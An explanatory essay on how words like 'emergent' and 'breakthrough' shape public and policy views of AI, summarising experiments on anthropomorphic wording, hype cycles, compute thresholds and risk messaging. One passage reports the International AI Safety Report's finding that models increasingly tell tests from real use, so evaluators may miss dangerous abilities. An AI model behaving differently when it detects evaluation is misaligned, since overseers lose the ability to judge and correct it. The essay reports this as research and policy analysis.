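The word "emergent" often appears beside phrases that imply a machine has a mind, though it does not imply this itself. Examples include the "aha moment" in DeepSeek's paper and the claim on "60 Minutes" that AI systems were teaching themselves skills. Critics worry that such phrases lead people to trust AI too much or to fear that it has plans of its own.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human-like terms changes how people see it. They took published articles about language models and recommendation systems and prepared two versions of each, with and without human-like descriptions. In one article, the human-like version said that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understood the mechanisms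 behind them. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. A separate group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks. The researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 815 participants.

The researchers reported their results as Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The articles about catastrophe, however, made people less positive about AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confident that testing could make AI safe (about 37). There was no clear evidence that these articles changed whether people thought humans might lose control of AI.

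An earlier experiment had a similar result. Inie, Druga and colleagues asked 954 people whether they would trust various invented products (*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, 2024). Human-like descriptions did not make people more likely to trust the products overall, although the effect may vary with the type of product. The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of such descriptions, was one of the researchers.

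These experiments were short, and years of repeated exposure might have a larger effect. People also have their own metaphors for AI, which may weaken the effect of a single phrase in an article. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors from Americans and sorted them into 20 common types.

Another reason not to apply these results directly to "phase transition" is that Hou and colleagues changed only the style of each article, and they concluded that substance probably matters more. Calling a gain a phase transition is partly a factual claim that the change was abrupt. Readers may respond to that claim even if they ignore a metaphor about thinking. An experiment could test this by describing the same test scores to one group as a "phase transition" and to another as "a rise from 8 to 80 per cent".

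### Who answers for an ability that "emerged"?

A company can write that a skill "emerged" without mentioning that its staff chose the training data, decided to build a larger model and released it. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that organisations may overstate how independent AI systems are and so obscure the human decisions behind them.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether similar differences in wording change whom people hold responsible for harm. One version of their text said that recommendation systems strongly influence what people buy, and the other said that companies use the systems to do so. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for a harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. For both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording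 on how much responsibility participants assigned to the developer.

The better defence of the word is that it is sometimes accurate, since OpenAI did not set out to make GPT-3 good at addition. But somebody can still be responsible for the decision that led to an unplanned result, and a developer who cannot foresee what a model will do has more reason to test it. The word is more harmful in company announcements, because readers need to know what the company trained the model to do and often have no other way to find out.

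### Promises and disappointment

Sociologists of expectations study how promises about technology change what people do, whether or not the promises come true. Harro van Lente, one of the field's founders, described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Researchers say that a technology will soon be possible, funders give them money and time to develop it, and rivals join in for fear of being left behind. Everyone then judges the results against the original promise.

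Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" was a marketing device from the start. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, when they needed a label that would cover a mixture of problems, appeal to a funder and set them apart from the rival field of cybernetics. An appealing label makes it easier to promise more than any one project can deliver, though it does not make the research worthless.

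Machine translation is an early example of such promises going unmet and losing funding. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated about 60 Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Some of the researchers expected to solve machine translation within three to five years. In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most of the funding stopped. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that no part of AI had yet produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and support fell there too. Another boom ended in the late 1980s, after companies found that "expert systems", programs built from specialists' rules, were expensive to update.

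The critics were right that the promises had failed. But the end of a boom does not reliably predict what a technology can eventually do, since computers now translate between most major languages. This history also does not show that the word "breakthrough" caused the disappointments, because the researchers made specific predictions with dates as well.

Some people were disappointed when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, because it seemed less of a leap than they had hoped. By METR's measure of task length, it was slightly ahead of the trend. Expecting a jump had led them to see steady, rapid progress as a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are known for doubting predictions of imminent superintelligence, told readers whom GPT-5 had drawn towards their view that they might have misunderstood it (*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, 2025). Their original essay, *AI as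 Normal Technology*, counts electricity and the internet as normal, and they do not use the word to mean mundane or predictable.

Investors today may also rely less on surprising leaps than the word "breakthrough" suggests. AI companies have announced plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and the case for that spending rests largely on scaling laws, which describe smooth improvement.

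### The opposite mistake

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in the largest AI experiments. It warned of a "dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". When Stanford HAI publicised the mirage paper that May, it quoted this line and told readers they could "perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed".

The paper does not justify that advice. It weakens the claim that abilities appear without warning, but gradual improvement can be dangerous too. A model that gets slightly better each month at breaking into computers will eventually be good enough for a criminal to use. This may happen quickly, since steady growth could explain even the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores.

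People find exponential growth hard to anticipate. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a study of how to communicate AI risk, lists "exponential growth bias" among the reasons warnings fail. If a model can do one-hour tasks in January and two-hour tasks in May, someone who expects another hour every four months will predict four-hour tasks by the following January. If the length instead doubles every four months, the model will be doing eight-hour tasks by then, twice the forecast, without any sudden jump in ability.

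Low expectations can also affect policy. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, found that people generally thought transformative developments in AI unlikely, and warned that this could lead governments to invest too little in long-term safety. The survey did not measure whether that had happened, and with a response rate of 25 per cent, its sample may not be typical of Swedes. But people who expect little from AI have little reason to ask for preparations, and an article that calls AI abilities a mirage weakens that reason further.

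### Emergence in policy

This language entered policy mainly through the argument that nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) called this the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". The paper proposed safety standards, registration and possibly licences for "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

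Anderljung and colleagues gave several reasons for expecting surprises, but only the first involves a jump in the model's own ability. The first was that models had suddenly improved at arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They also pointed out that nobody can test a general model on every possible task, and that a model can gain abilities after its release if a user discovers a better prompt, such as "Let's think step by step", or connects the model to a search engine or a calculator.

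An appendix contains two objections to the mirage paper. The first, which Barak also makes, is that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter. The second is that it is unclear which smooth measure a forecaster should use instead. One wrong answer to a maths problem may be numerically close to the right one, while another is far off because of a single slip, such as multiplying instead of dividing. Either could count as "less wrong", and the two measures could lead to different forecasts. Schaeffer and colleagues' later work on multiple-choice tests supports this objection.

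The paper's recommendations differ in how much they depend on sudden change:

| Proposal | Does it need sharp jumps? |
|---|---|
| Test each new model before release | No. It is enough that forecasts of particular abilities are poor. |
| Test again after release, for example every three months | No. New prompts and tools can add abilities to an unchanged model. |
| Limit how much more computation each model uses than the last one known to be safe | No. A large gain within one step is enough, however smooth the curve. |
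| Test more often during training | Largely. If dangerous abilities grew slowly, occasional tests would catch them. |

The mirage argument therefore mainly affects the last of these, where researchers have also found some of the best evidence of real jumps, such as the abrupt changes between saved copies of the Pythia models. Steinhardt's worry that institutions will respond too slowly does not depend on jumps either, since progress only has to be faster than the institutions' response.

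Anderljung and colleagues also suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as a simple test for which models to regulate. At the time, that much computation would have cost about $100 million or more. Governments adopted the same idea. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" above 10²⁵ operations. The Act's preamble adds that people may better understand a model's full range of abilities once the model is on the market.

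The case for such a threshold rests partly on particular abilities being hard to predict from computation, but it also requires computation to be a fair guide to a model's general ability. Its weakness, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged, is that better methods let developers get more ability from the same computation, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models. By December 2026 this had happened at Anthropic. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

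The current edition of the main international assessment relies much less on sudden jumps. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may choose measures that don't work, and one that waits may leave people unprotected. They consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss an existing dangerous ability. The report makes no policy recommendations, but its summary would support most of the tests that Anderljung and colleagues proposed even if abilities improved smoothly with scale.

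### Warning or advertisement?

A warning that a product may develop unexpected powers also implies that the product is powerful. An essay in Undark asks "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", since the people who build and profit from AI are often the ones warning of its existential risk. One of its answers is that talking about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than dealing with the harm its products do now. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the related risk that rules may end up favouring the industry, because regulators need the companies' expertise, and that licences could concentrate power in the few companies that hold them.

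The case for warning anyway rests on the stakes. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public discussion of risk, criticises a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A company's motives do not change that calculation, though they are a good reason to ask for outside evidence. Commercial motives also cannot explain every warning, because many come from academics with nothing to sell.

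Critics also say that dramatic warnings distract people from present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought stories of superintelligence could do this. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, and showed a control group nothing.

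The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment people's ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points. The best evidence for the critics came from the second experiment, in which people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

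*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also concludes that the charge of distraction is largely unsupported, because attention to current harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of existential risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts the result for individuals but adds that institutions may behave differently. A person can worry about two things at once, but research funders and parliamentary committees have limited budgets and time, so experiments on headlines cannot rule out distraction in institutions.

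Such warnings do not work very well as advertising or as a call to action. When *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children were the most effective. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that short texts about AI safety did not significantly change AI experts' views.

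### Sudden ability and slow institutions

The debate over jumps matters most to people who expect society to change as fast as the models do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) dispute that assumption. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of that transformation.

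Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions about AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between an ability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously but give little weight to the obstacles, because they expect superintelligence to remove them. Some of the industry's fiercest critics take the same position and therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. Others see the obstacles clearly but treat existing institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want more work that takes both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

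Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They also ask whether testing could be made faster, for instance through computer simulation. On this view, a sudden gain in a model's ability to design drugs would not suddenly improve health, and gradual improvements to the rules for trials might help more.

Some researchers see a growing gap between tasks whose results a computer can check, where AI has improved rapidly, and long, open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. A record score on checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to performance on open-ended work, and readers can rarely tell from a headline about a "leap" which kind of task was involved.

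Their argument is strongest for uses that need the cooperation of hospitals, employers or regulators, and weaker for misuse. Someone who breaks into a computer network does not have to wait for a clinical trial or retrain a workforce, so a jump in hacking ability such as the one measured in Claude Mythos Preview can have effects within weeks. As a partial answer, Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, because they expect highly capable models to be widely available whatever governments do.

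### A more exact headline

A few facts can usually replace these words. Bengio and colleagues did this in one sentence of their summary, writing that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with under ten minutes a year earlier. The sentence gives the task, a measure of success and the earlier level, so readers can judge for themselves whether the change is a breakthrough.

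A typical headline about GPT-3 might have been:

> AI suddenly teaches itself arithmetic

"AI" could be any system. "Suddenly" suggests that one model improved overnight. "Teaches itself" implies an intention and leaves out the company, and "arithmetic" covers far more than the test did. A more exact version would be:

> OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model gets 80% of three-digit additions exactly right; next largest got 8%, six smaller ones under 1%

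This headline names the task, the metric, the models and the trend across the smaller sizes. A headline about a new product should give the trend over time, such as how many months ahead of earlier models the product is. The headline is long, so an editor might move the comparison into the article's first sentence. The article should also mention the large gap in size between the top two models.
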